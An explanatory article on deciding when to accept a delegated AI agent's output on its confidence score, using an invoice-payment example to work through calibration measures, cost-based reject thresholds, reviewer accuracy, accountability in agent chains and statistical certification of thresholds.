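# When to accept an AI agent's work on its own confidence, and who answers for delegated work

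## Delegated work and the decision to accept it

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over several steps, using tools such as search, code or payment systems. Agents increasingly hand parts of their tasks to other agents. The person or agent that receives the result has to decide whether to use it, check it or pass it to a human. If the result is wrong, someone has to answer for it, and whoever accepted it usually takes on some of that responsibility.

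*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an agent as working in a loop. The model plans a step, uses a tool to carry it out, observes the result and plans again. This lets the agent try another approach when one fails. But two runs of the same task can involve quite different steps, so the person receiving the work cannot simply check that the agent followed the right ones.

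An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and hands the parts to other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes one. A lead agent receives a research question, draws up a plan and starts several sub-agents, typically three to five, which search in parallel and return their findings for the lead agent to combine. The hand-off was a weak point in early versions, when the lead agent wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent then looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic responded by having the lead agent give every sub-agent an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries.

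A sub-agent may delegate part of its task to another agent. A delegation chain is the sequence of hand-offs from the person who set the task to the agent that does a given piece of it. The principal is the person or organisation the work is done for. When Reid and colleagues consulted Australian industry in mid-2026, they found few firms deliberately connecting agents across business functions. Coding was the main exception, because commercial coding tools already start worker agents on sub-tasks.

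*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a framework for delegation among agents, points out that delegating work also assigns authority and responsibility. Lawyers have long held the same view of human agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions the agent has agreed to perform for a principal. The agent needs actual or apparent authority to appoint a subagent, and is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. These rules were written for persons, however, and an AI agent cannot pay damages.

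### An example: paying invoices

Suppose a firm asks an orchestrator to pay its supplier invoices. The orchestrator delegates to agent B the task of checking each invoice against the purchase order and delivery record. When a supplier bills in foreign currency, B delegates the conversion to agent C. Having a person review an invoice costs the firm $20, and a wrong payment costs it $400.

The costs are invented, but the set-up is ordinary. Forrester, which sells advice on such systems, reports in *Top Agentic AI Use Cases For AP Automation In 2026* that invoice capture already runs without people at many organisations. *MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes a pipeline in production that classifies documents, splits and parses them, extracts the data and validates it. The extraction agent attaches a confidence score to each field. A document goes to a human reviewer if it fails a validation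 rule or scores below a threshold, which operators typically set between 80 and 90%. Review takes about 45 seconds per flagged document, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice entirely by hand. The $20 review is therefore a longer check, equivalent to about twenty minutes of an accountant's time at $60 an hour.

When B returns a match, the orchestrator has four options. It can accept the match and pay. It can run an automated check, which may cost only cents. It can escalate, which means passing the match to a person for $20. Or it can reject the match and have B or another agent redo the work, which causes a delay. B faces the same choice over every conversion that C returns. The choice depends largely on whether a mistake can be undone. A wrong entry in a draft payment list is easy to correct, but money that has left the account may be hard to get back, so the check has to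 come before the payment.

### What a check can consist of

In one example, a supplier in Toronto sends an invoice for "$1,400", meaning Canadian dollars, and the purchase order also reads "$1,400". C treats the amount as US dollars and leaves it unchanged. At a rate of 1.40 Canadian dollars to the US dollar, the firm owes US$1,000, so it overpays by US$400.

The easiest form of verification is a test against fixed rules. In Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline, the rules include that subtotal plus tax equals the total, that the invoice date precedes the due date, and that the currency code is valid. The Toronto invoice passes all three, since its arithmetic is correct and "USD" is a valid code, though the wrong one for this invoice. When such checks pass, the pipeline raises the confidence score of the validated fields to near certainty. That is reasonable when the rules can detect the error,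 but here it would make matters worse by giving a wrong field a very high score.

A second model can also grade the output. Anthropic tried several arrangements for its research system and chose a single call to a model that returns a score from 0 to 1 and a pass or fail, which agreed best with human judgement. But models tend to make the same mistakes, so a grader that also reads "$" as US dollars would approve C's conversion. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of over 350 language models by Kim and co-authors, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

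A human expert might well notice the Toronto address. People testing Anthropic's system found that early agents preferred content farms to academic sources, which the automated evaluations had missed. In a test of 100 documents, Gosmar and Zenezini measured 92.5% accuracy with automated validation alone and 98.5% once people corrected the output. The gain is six documents in a small sample, but it is in the expected direction. However, human review gets worse with volume. Reviewers who face a long queue of mostly correct outputs come to trust them too readily, and Reid and colleagues warn that approval can become a reflex.

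The strongest form of checking is a formal proof. Tomašev and colleagues describe cryptographic proofs that let an agent show that a specified program ran correctly on a given input. C could supply one for every conversion, but the proofs would not reveal the Toronto error, because the program ran correctly on an input with the wrong currency label.

Some errors escape because each agent's piece gets a check but no stage compares the final output with what the user asked for. Reid and colleagues call this the task verification gap. Even if C converts correctly and B matches correctly, the firm could still pay the same invoice twice.

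### Confidence scores and how to measure them

Since a person cannot review every output at $20 each, the receiver needs a way to pick out the doubtful ones. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that an output is correct. It may come from a separate model or a statistical method, or the agent may state it, which is called self-reported confidence. The receiver sets an acceptance threshold, the score at or above which it uses an output without further checking. The receiver can use decision theory to derive that threshold from the two costs. Whether the scores are reliable enough for this use has to be measured, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) collects the standard measures.

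Confidence scores are calibrated if outputs with confidence *p* are correct a fraction *p* of the time. Formally, Pr(*Y* = 1 | *c* = *p*) = *p* for every value *p* that occurs, where *c* is the score and *Y* is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose B matches 100 invoices and gets 90 right. Its scores are perfectly calibrated if it gives 50 matches a confidence of 0.98, of which 49 are right, and the other 50 a confidence of 0.82, of which 41 are right.

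Now suppose B gives all 100 invoices a score of 0.90. Ninety are right, so these scores are perfectly calibrated too. But they are useless for deciding which invoices a person should look at, because any threshold will accept all 100 or none. Lin and colleagues note that a constant score equal to the average success rate is always calibrated, and they trace the underlying distinction to the statisticians DeGroot and Fienberg in 1983.

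The constant score lacks discrimination, the ability to rank correct outputs above wrong ones. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen correct match has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. With 90 correct and 10 wrong matches, there are 900 such pairs. Under the two-level scores, the correct match ranks higher in 441 pairs, the two tie in 418, and the wrong match ranks higher in 41, for an AUROC of 0.72. Under the constant score, every pair ties, so the AUROC is 0.5, the value expected from random scores.

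Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. To compute it, one sorts the outputs into bins by confidence score, finds the gap in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of outputs in its bin. Suppose an overconfident B attaches 0.99 to the better 50 invoices and 0.95 to the worse 50, and its accuracy is 0.98 on the first group and 0.82 on the second. The gaps are 0.01 and 0.13, so the ECE is 0.07.

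The Brier score is the average of (*c* − *Y*)², and lower is better. A confidence of 0.98 gives a squared error of 0.0004 if the match is right and 0.9604 if it is wrong, so confident errors raise the average most. The Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination.

Coverage is the share of outputs that the receiver accepts without escalation. The table compares the three versions of B at a threshold of 0.90, the top of Gosmar and Zenezini's typical range. The last column totals the cost at $20 for each review and $400 for each wrong payment, and optimistically assumes that reviewers catch every error.

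| Scores that B attaches | ECE | AUROC | Brier score | Coverage | Cost per 100 invoices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 on 50, 0.82 on 50 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.084 | 50% | $1,400 |
| 0.90 on all 100 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.090 | 100% | $4,000 |
| 0.99 on 50, 0.95 on 50 | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.092 | 100% | $4,000 |

The overconfident agent has the worst ECE and the worst Brier score, but its problem is much easier to fix than the constant agent's. If the firm raises the threshold to 0.97, it accepts the better half of the overconfident agent's work and reviews the worse half, and the cost falls to $1,400. With the constant agent, the firm can do no better than review everything, for $2,000. A firm that chose by ECE alone, or even by Brier score alone, would prefer the constant agent.

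Another weakness of ECE is that it depends on the choice of bins. Suppose B gets its scores backwards, attaching 0.98 to the worse half and 0.82 to the better half. If a single bin covers everything from 0.8 to 1, the average confidence and the accuracy are both 0.90, so the ECE is zero. Splitting that bin at 0.9 raises the ECE to 0.16. Lin and colleagues note that such choices can change which method scores best.

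These measures are harder to apply to agents. They all need someone to mark each output right or wrong, and such labels are often unavailable for the middle steps of a long task. AUROC can be high for a score that only tracks output length, if longer outputs also fail more often. A curve of error against coverage leaves out the consequences of stopping an agent halfway, when part of the work is done and some of it may be irreversible.

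### Who caused it and who authorised it

Suppose the firm overpays the Toronto supplier and wants to know who is responsible. Reid and colleagues distinguish causal attribution, which identifies the agent that caused the outcome, from principal attribution, which identifies who authorised the action.

These questions can have different answers. C mislabelled the currency, so C's step is an obvious candidate for the cause, although B accepted the figure and the orchestrator paid it. The payment may still have been within the authority that the firm gave. In another case, every figure is right, but the orchestrator pays an invoice above the firm's limit, so the payment is unauthorised. In a third case, an agent that lacks permission to change a supplier's bank details asks one that has it, and the second agent treats the request as a sanctioned instruction. Security engineers call this the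 confused deputy problem.

Investigators need different records to answer each question. To find a cause, they need a trace, the record of what each agent received, did and returned. Even a complete trace may not show the cause, because the decisive step can be hard to identify, and sometimes there is none because the harm came from several steps that were each reasonable. To find who authorised an action, investigators need a link from every agent to a named person or organisation, and shared credentials break that link. If B and five other agents all log in through one service account, the firm may know which payment went wrong but not who authorised it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists accountability risks separately from those of privilege, design, behaviour and structure.

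### Kinds of evidence

Decision theory gives the acceptance rule with the lowest expected loss once someone supplies the losses and the probabilities, but it cannot establish that an agent reporting 0.9 confidence is right 90% of the time. A firm needs labelled records to check that, meaning past outputs that someone has marked right or wrong. These records show the error rate among outputs above any given confidence threshold, as long as new work resembles the old.

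In controlled experiments, researchers give agents tasks with known answers and vary one condition at a time. These experiments can show whether agents' confidence tracks correctness and what makes it track better. The tasks are usually tidier than real work, such as processing a supplier's invoices, and a finding about one model may not hold for its successor. Researchers can also use probability theory and causal theory to prove what follows from stated assumptions about a chain of agents, but the conclusions are only as reliable as those assumptions.

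Annotated failure records are traces of failed runs in which people have marked the agent and step at fault. They can be used to study how systems break and to measure how often a method finds the marked agent and step. They contain only failures, so they cannot be used to estimate how often systems fail. Statutes and legal rules establish who must answer for a loss, at least where courts have applied them to similar facts. Design proposals are the weakest of these kinds of evidence until someone builds and tests them.

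## What decision theory says about when to accept

### The threshold from two costs

When B returns a match, the orchestrator can pay the invoice or send it to a person. Let *p* be the probability that the match is right. Paying costs nothing extra if it is right and $400 if it is wrong, so the expected cost of accepting is (1 − *p*) × $400. Escalating costs $20 in either case, as long as the reviewer catches every error. Accepting is therefore at least as cheap when (1 − *p*) × $400 is no more than $20. In general:

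accept when *p* ≥ 1 − (review cost / error cost).

For the invoices, a review costs $20 and an error costs $400, so the threshold is 1 − 20/400 = 0.95. If a match has a 0.97 probability of being correct, the expected loss from accepting it without review is $12, so the orchestrator should pay the invoice. At 0.90, the expected loss is $40, so the $20 review is worthwhile.

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. A better agent meets the threshold more often but doesn't change it. If the ratio differs between invoices, so does the threshold. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule this way, with a separate rejection cost for each case. A payment that would cost $4,000 if wrong needs a 0.995 probability of being correct to be accepted without review. One that would cost $40 needs a probability of only 0.50, and one that would cost less than $20 is never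 worth reviewing.

We can use the same arithmetic to work out the error cost that a threshold implies. Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline typically uses thresholds of 80 to 90%, which are right if an error costs five to ten times as much as a review. At $60 an hour, a 45-second review costs $0.75, so the implied cost of an error is $3.75 to $7.50. That seems low for accounting data, unless the scores understate the pipeline's accuracy.

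The rule comes from research on character recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) described the best rule for a machine that may refuse to classify an input. *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (Agrawala, 1977) reprinted the paper alongside Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. The usual statement of Chow's rule assigns a loss of 1 to a misreading and a smaller loss λ to a refusal, and the machine should refuse when its most probable reading has a probability below 1 − λ. Dividing the invoice costs by $400 gives λ = 0.05 and the same threshold of 0.95.

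Chow's rule does not need an exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that when λ is 0.2, it is enough to know that the probability exceeds 0.8. Similarly, the orchestrator would pay whether B reported 0.96 or 0.999. B's scores only need to fall on the correct side of 0.95, and expected calibration error may reveal little about whether they do, because it averages over all scores.

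DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, apply the rule to language models. Their first theorem shows that if confidence is perfectly calibrated, 1 − (review cost / error cost) is the unique threshold that minimises expected cost. The threshold is unique only if some outputs have probabilities close to it. For example, if B gives half its matches 0.98 and the other half 0.82, the firm pays $1,400 per 100 invoices whether it sets the threshold at 0.85 or 0.95. The exact threshold therefore matters little to a firm with few scores near it.

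### When the reviewer misses errors

Suppose the reviewer catches only a fraction *d* of wrong matches. Escalating then costs $20 plus the expected cost of the errors that slip through, which is (1 − *p*) × (1 − *d*) × $400. Comparing this with the cost of accepting gives a new rule:

accept when *p* ≥ 1 − review cost / (*d* × error cost).

If the reviewer catches only 60% of errors (*d* = 0.6), the threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.917. The firm should then accept more work unchecked, because the same $20 review removes fewer errors. For example, a match with a 0.93 probability of being correct carries $28 of expected error. A perfect reviewer would remove all $28, which justifies the $20 cost, but a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would remove only $16.80. If *d* falls to 0.05, the threshold reaches zero and review is never worth buying.

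None of this makes the firm better off. With scores of 0.98 and 0.82, B makes nine errors in the half that the firm reviews, and a reviewer with *d* = 0.6 misses 3.6 of them on average, which raises the cost per 100 invoices from $1,400 to $2,840. That is still less than the $4,000 cost of accepting everything. But the firm would probably gain more from better reviewers than from a better threshold.

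Reviewers are also better at some cases than others. If they catch 90% of currency errors but only 20% of errors in long parts lists, the thresholds are 0.944 and 0.75. Learning to defer, which Madras and co-authors proposed in 2018, trains the system to account for this by handing over a case when its own expected loss exceeds the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. But Lin and colleagues describe a 2020 result by Mozannar and Sontag, who showed that common training objectives based on confidence can miss the best policy even with unlimited data. Their remedy adds "defer" to the answers the model can choose.

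### Adding a cheap automated check

An automated check gives the orchestrator a third option. Suppose it costs $1 and catches half of B's errors, while a human review costs $20 and catches all of them. Assume also that neither raises false alarms and that correcting a known error is free. The expected costs are then (1 − *p*) × $400 for accepting, $1 + (1 − *p*) × $200 for the check, and $20 for the review.

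| Probability that the match is right | Accept | Automated check | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.998 | $0.80 | $1.40 | $20 |
| 0.95 | $20 | $11 | $20 |
| 0.90 | $40 | $21 | $20 |
| 0.80 | $80 | $41 | $20 |

Accepting and checking cost the same when (1 − *p*) × $200 = $1, so the upper threshold is 0.995. Checking and reviewing cost the same when (1 − *p*) × $200 = $19, so the lower threshold is 0.905. The orchestrator should pay at once when *p* is above 0.995, run the check when it is between the two thresholds, and ask a person to review the match when it is below 0.905. The check replaces review for matches between 0.905 and 0.95, and it replaces acceptance without a check for those between 0.95 and 0.995.

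With *k* for the cost of the check and *a* for the fraction of errors it catches, the thresholds are:

upper: 1 − *k* / (*a* × error cost)

lower: 1 − (review cost − *k*) / ((*d* − *a*) × error cost)

These formulas assume that the reviewer catches more errors than the check. The middle band exists only if *k*/*a* is less than the review cost divided by *d*, meaning that the check must cost less per error caught than the reviewer. The lower threshold is very sensitive to the gap between *d* and *a*. If the reviewer catches 60% of errors and the check catches 50%, the lower threshold drops to 0.525, because the reviewer costs $19 more but catches only 10 percentage points more of the errors.

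How much a pass raises the confidence score should also depend on what share of errors the check catches. By Bayes' rule, if a match with a score of 0.90 passes a check that catches half of errors, its score should rise to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.10 × 0.5), or 0.947. Gosmar and Zenezini's pipeline gives validated fields near certainty, which would be right only if the check caught nearly all errors.

### When confidence runs too high

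If B's reports are 0.20 too high, a reported 0.95 means a true probability of 0.75. Paying then costs $100 in expected errors, while a review would cost $20. The orchestrator's threshold is nominally 0.95 but effectively 0.75, so it wrongly accepts every match with a true probability between 0.75 and 0.95.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's second theorem states that if every estimate is off by the same amount, the expected cost increases with that amount, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. An underconfident agent can at worst cause the firm to review everything, which wastes at most $20 per invoice, but an overconfident agent can waste up to $380 per invoice, the cost of a wrong payment minus the cost of the review that would have prevented it. A firm that does not know which way its agent errs should therefore lean towards review, at least while reviewers have time.

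If the firm knew the bias, it could add it to the threshold. With a bias of 0.20, the new threshold would be 1.15, and the firm would have to review everything because no score can exceed 1. That limit also means the bias cannot stay constant near the top of the scale. If B reports 1.00 for every match with a true probability of 0.80 or more, no threshold can separate its best matches from its mediocre ones.

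Errors in the estimates can also run in different directions. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. B might need one threshold for invoices it marks as matching and another for those it marks as mismatched.

### Irreversible steps, partial work and limited reviewer time

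Chow's rule covers a single decision at fixed costs. An agent makes many decisions in a row, and the costs change as it works.

Correcting an error might cost $5 while a payment is still in a draft list. That is less than the cost of a review, so the orchestrator should continue without one. The $400 cost applies only once the money has left the account. Lin and colleagues treat the timing of a review as an optimal stopping problem, in which the agent chooses when to stop waiting and act. Waiting can bring useful evidence, such as a delivery note that arrives the next morning. But asking for help is much less useful after an irreversible step, so even an accurate confidence score doesn't help if it drops only after the payment.

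Stopping partway through a batch can also be expensive. Suppose the orchestrator has paid 30 of a supplier's 60 invoices when a doubtful one comes up, and the reviewer needs an extra $30 of time to work out what the orchestrator has already done. Escalating now costs $50, so the threshold falls to 0.875. A match at 0.90 confidence would have justified a review before the batch started, but it no longer does. This is a reason to check doubtful items before starting a batch.

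Reviewers also have limited time. If B gives 50 of its 100 matches a probability of 0.82 but the reviewers can handle only 30, the firm cannot follow the basic rule. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes Pietraszek's approach, which minimises cost while keeping the share of cases the classifier declines to decide below a set limit. This amounts to raising the assumed cost of a review until the reviewers can handle all the cases sent to them. Reviewing a 0.82 match prevents $72 of expected error, so the firm should act as if a review cost $72.

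When invoices differ in size, the firm should rank them by the expected loss a review would prevent, rather than by confidence. A match with 0.98 confidence and $4,000 at stake has an expected loss of $80, while one with 0.90 confidence and $400 at stake has an expected loss of $40. The reviewer should therefore check the $4,000 match first, even though the agent is more confident in it.

### Whether intervening would change the result

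A threshold on *p* works when the benefit of escalating depends only on *p*. In the basic rule, that benefit is (1 − *p*) × *d* × $400 − $20, which grows steadily as *p* falls. If *d* varies between outputs, a more doubtful output may be a worse use of a reviewer's time than a less doubtful one.

Suppose B gives each of two matches a probability of 0.40. On one invoice, the supplier mistyped the order number, and a clerk can find the right one in a minute. On the other, the warehouse never recorded the delivery, so the clerk has no more information than B, and the firm should return the invoice to the supplier. The risk of error is the same, but a review helps only with the mistyped number.

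Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, build their analysis on the difference that intervening makes. This quantity, the intervention advantage, is

E[*U* | intervene, *h*] − E[*U* | continue, *h*],

where *h* is everything that has happened so far and *U* is the value of the outcome minus all costs. With only two options, the controller should intervene when the advantage is positive. With more, it should compare the expected value of each. Better calibration does not solve the problem, because recalibrating a score gives two outputs with the same old score the same new one.

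Zhang and colleagues tested this in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent carries out chores through text commands. They replayed runs to a chosen point, then tried each option from there: continuing, handing over to an expert, or quitting. Among states with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% and quitting in 48%. Recalibration cut one confidence score's calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on the score got no better. When the researchers trained the same type of model on the same inputs to predict the value of intervening instead of the risk of failure, the average shortfall from the best option fell from 0.513 to 0.094.

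That comparison used a perfect expert. In a more realistic test on 300 new tasks, the stronger model GPT-5.4 took over when called. A controller based on failure risk handed over 48% of tasks and had an overall success rate of 37%. One trained on the outcomes of intervening handed over 35% and had an overall success rate of 45%, which also beat the 40% from handing over every task. This is encouraging, but the agents were small. When a failure lost as many points as a success earned, the better controller beat quitting immediately by only 0.03 points per task. The gains were also small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer. The logical point still holds in these cases, but its practical value depends on having help that works.

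Intervening can also do harm. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used a critic model that predicted agents' failures with an AUROC of 0.94. When it predicted a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. One agent's success rate on a question-answering test then fell by about 26 percentage points. Vasudev and colleagues show that intervention raises the success rate only if

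failure rate > disruption rate / (recovery rate + disruption rate),

where the recovery rate is the share of failing runs that intervention rescues and the disruption rate is the share of successful runs that it spoils. A reviewer who fixes 60% of wrong matches but spoils 5% of right ones helps only if more than 7.7% of matches are wrong. If B is right 95% of the time, having this reviewer look at everything would increase the number of errors, even if the reviews were free.

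### When people choose how carefully to check

So far the reviewer's skill *d* has been fixed, but people decide how carefully to check, and they may not bear the full consequences of a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can either do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI system and choose how much effort to spend checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task. The worker weighs success against their own effort, while the employer cares more about success and bears only part of the effort.

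The worker's best choice is always to do everything by hand, delegate everything without checking, or delegate everything and check. For any given amount of checking, the worker's payoff changes linearly with the share of tasks delegated, so the best share is none or all. A tiny change in ability can therefore switch a worker between delegating nothing and delegating everything.

In the paper's main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time and the AI 65%. The worker has two abilities, each measured from 0 to 1: efficiency at doing the task and reliability at checking. For an efficiency of 0.80, the paper's formulas imply that the worker switches from doing everything by hand to delegating everything when checking reliability rises above about 0.35. Just above that point, the worker puts in about three-quarters of the maximum checking effort and catches 35% of the AI's errors. This small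 improvement in checking ability therefore lowers the success rate from 75% to 74%. The worker loses nothing by switching, because the saved effort makes up for the extra failures, but the employer is slightly worse off.

The damage is greater among people who check poorly. When checking reliability is below about 0.16, a worker whose efficiency is just over 0.72 does everything by hand and succeeds 75% of the time, while one just under it delegates everything unchecked and succeeds 65% of the time. A better AI system can extend the problem to more workers. If its success rate rises to 70%, the switching point moves from 0.72 to 0.86, so some workers who used to succeed 75% of the time by hand now deliver unchecked work that is right 70% of the time.

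Some transitions are gradual. Among workers who already delegate everything, checking effort rises smoothly from zero as reliability improves. Huang and colleagues also find that adding a cost that grows with the square of the share delegated produces partial delegation and makes the jump less abrupt.

The results depend on the strong assumptions that the worker is rational and knows how often both they and the AI succeed, and that all tasks are equally hard. They also assume that extra checking brings diminishing returns and takes increasing effort, and that a worker who redoes a task is unaffected by the AI's earlier answer. Huang and colleagues relax several of these assumptions and still find the same broad pattern. Workers who overestimate the AI delegate even more, and time pressure can rule out manual work or careful checking.

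The evidence from real work is thin. The paper fits the model to one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician succeeded on 44.7% alone and 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone succeeded on 36.8%. The fitted model implies that this clinician should work alone, though the researchers present this as an illustration rather than a test. Still, the model is a good reason for a company not to assume that *d* will stay the same when the company changes its agent, its workload or its reviewers' pay. One remedy Huang and colleagues examine is to reward checking directly where the employer can observe it, which makes unchecked delegation less attractive.

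### The missing probabilities and costs

Every threshold above assumes that the probabilities and costs are known. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that Chow's analysis requires complete knowledge of probabilities that are usually unknown in real problems. An agent's reported confidence is a poor substitute for those probabilities, since most of the models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested overestimated their accuracy.

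*Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes rejection for ambiguity, where a case could plausibly go either way, from rejection for novelty, where the case is unlike anything in the training data. Chow's rule deals with ambiguity. If B meets an invoice format it has never seen, its 0.97 confidence may mean very little, and the firm needs some other way to notice that the format is new.

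The costs are uncertain as well. If a wrong payment costs $200, the threshold should be 0.90, and if it costs $800, the threshold should be 0.975. The cost depends on how often suppliers return overpayments, how long staff spend chasing them and whether an auditor finds the error first. Accountants can estimate these factors from the firm's history. The probabilities are harder to obtain because they require labelled records.

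## How to set a threshold from past results

A firm can estimate the missing probabilities from labelled records of past work. Suppose it has 1,000 past matches from agent B, each with B's confidence score and an accountant's verdict. It wants the lowest acceptance threshold at which it can be fairly sure that no more than 10% of accepted matches will be wrong. The error rate in the records is only an estimate, and a small sample can contain unusually few errors by chance, so the firm needs a safety margin.

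### Scanning from strict to lenient

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses a procedure that a firm could follow in five steps:

1. Before looking at the results, fix the list of candidate thresholds, the target error rate α, and the chance δ of approving a threshold that really misses the target.
2. Start with the strictest threshold, and count the outputs it would accept and the errors among them.
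3. Compute an upper bound on the true error rate of the accepted outputs.
4. If the bound is at or below α, move to the next threshold down. At the first failure, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.
5. Test that threshold once on fresh labelled outputs.

The simplest upper bound is Hoeffding's. For *n* accepted outputs it is

observed error rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*).

With 6 errors in 300 accepted matches and δ = 0.1, the observed rate is 2% and the margin is √(3.00/600), or 7.1%. The bound is their sum, about 9.1%, which meets a 10% target but not a 5% target. The table shows the whole scan on invented records. Its last column uses the exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) bound, which applies when every output is either right or wrong.

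| Threshold | Accepted | Errors | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 200 | 2 | 9.7% | 2.6% |
| 0.95 | 300 | 6 | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| 0.90 | 500 | 20 | 9.5% | 5.4% |
| 0.85 | 700 | 49 | 11.6% | 8.4% |
| 0.80 | 900 | 90 | 14.1% | 11.4% |

With the Hoeffding bound and a 10% target, the first three thresholds pass and 0.85 fails, so the scan stops and the firm sets its threshold at 0.90. With a 5% target, the first threshold fails and the firm can't accept anything unchecked. The exact bound gives a threshold of 0.85 for the 10% target and 0.95 for the 5% target. Hoeffding's bound is wider because it also covers partial errors, such as an extraction that gets seven of ten fields right. The exact bound is better for right-or-wrong outputs, but the firm has to pick it in advance. If the firm computes both and keeps whichever passes, the guarantee about δ no longer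 holds.

Stopping at the first failure also guards against lucky results. If the firm tested every threshold and kept the most lenient one that passed, a single lucky result anywhere on the list could lead it to choose an unsafe threshold. If it tests them in a fixed order and stops at the first failure, it can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one on the list passes, and the chance of that is at most δ.

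The scan also needs to start at a threshold that accepts enough outputs. At δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding bound doesn't fall to 10% until a threshold accepts 150 outputs, even if none of them contain errors. If the first threshold on the list accepts only 50, the scan will fail there.

### How many labels a strict target needs

The exact bound has a simple form when nobody finds any errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent outputs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To certify a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, that chance must be no more than 5% when *p* is 1%, so

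*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1,

which means 299 outputs without a single error. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives the formula for documents such as invoices and gives about 2,995 outputs for a rate of 0.1%. At $20 a check, the first certificate costs about $6,000 and the second about $60,000.

These numbers assume independent outputs, but invoices built on one supplier's template tend to succeed or fail together, as Lonkar points out. If 299 clean invoices come from three suppliers, the firm has learned little about how the agent handles other suppliers' templates. It should sample across suppliers and compute the margin by supplier, which usually makes it wider.

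### Two kinds of guarantee

The scan is an instance of Learn-then-Test, a method from Angelopoulos and co-authors. For each threshold, the method tests the hypothesis that the error rate exceeds α, and it approves the threshold only if the labelled data reject that hypothesis. Because it tests many hypotheses, it must either fix their order, as above, or require stronger evidence against each one. It guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the labelled records, the true error rate among accepted outputs is at most α, assuming that the records and the new work are independent draws from the same distribution.

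Conformal risk control requires a weaker assumption and gives a weaker guarantee. It assumes only that the past and new outputs are exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely. It keeps the expected loss on the next output at or below α, averaged over all the sets of records the firm might have drawn. An unlucky set can still produce a threshold with an expected loss above α.

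The basic method also requires a loss that never rises as the threshold gets stricter. The error rate among accepted outputs can rise, because a stricter threshold may remove more right answers than wrong ones. The usual solution is to count the share of *all* outputs that are both accepted and wrong. The rule is then to take the most lenient threshold at which

(accepted errors + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ α,

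where *n* now counts all the labelled outputs. In the table, a 5% target gives a threshold of 0.85, since 50/1,001 is just under 5%. Yet 7% of the accepted matches at that threshold were wrong. A vendor who advertises a "5% guarantee" could mean either quantity, and the name of the method doesn't settle it: Kotte uses "conformal risk control" for the scan with the high-probability guarantee.

### The escalation that no method can avoid

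Some targets are out of reach without a lot of escalation. Let μ be the agent's error rate over all outputs and *q* the share it accepts. Accepted outputs may have an error rate of at most α, and escalated outputs can at worst all be wrong, so

μ ≤ α*q* + (1 − *q*).

Rearranging gives a minimum escalation rate of

1 − *q* ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α).

In one of Kotte's tests, a model with 72 billion parameters had an average error of 24% at finding names in news text. To bring that down to 10%, it must escalate at least 14/90, or 15.6%, of its outputs. A smaller model with 42% error must escalate at least 35.6%. A better agent can lower these minimums, but more labels or a tighter bound can't.

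An agent reaches the minimum escalation rate only if every output it escalates is wrong, which would take nearly perfect confidence scores. B is wrong on 10% of matches, so its minimum for a 2% target is 8.2%. It has to escalate 50% because its two confidence levels, 0.98 and 0.82, don't separate right matches from wrong ones well. The minimum is still useful as a first check because the firm can estimate it from the overall error rate before it has any confidence scores.

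### How often certification succeeds

Kotte tried the scan on six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models did eight sets of tasks, which involved finding names, answering questions, classifying, and extracting data into a fixed format. With up to six kinds of confidence score and four error targets of up to 20%, there were 716 configurations. At δ = 0.1, the Hoeffding bound certified 51 of them (7%). A bound that accounts for how much the errors vary certified 72, and one based on a betting argument certified 80 (11%).

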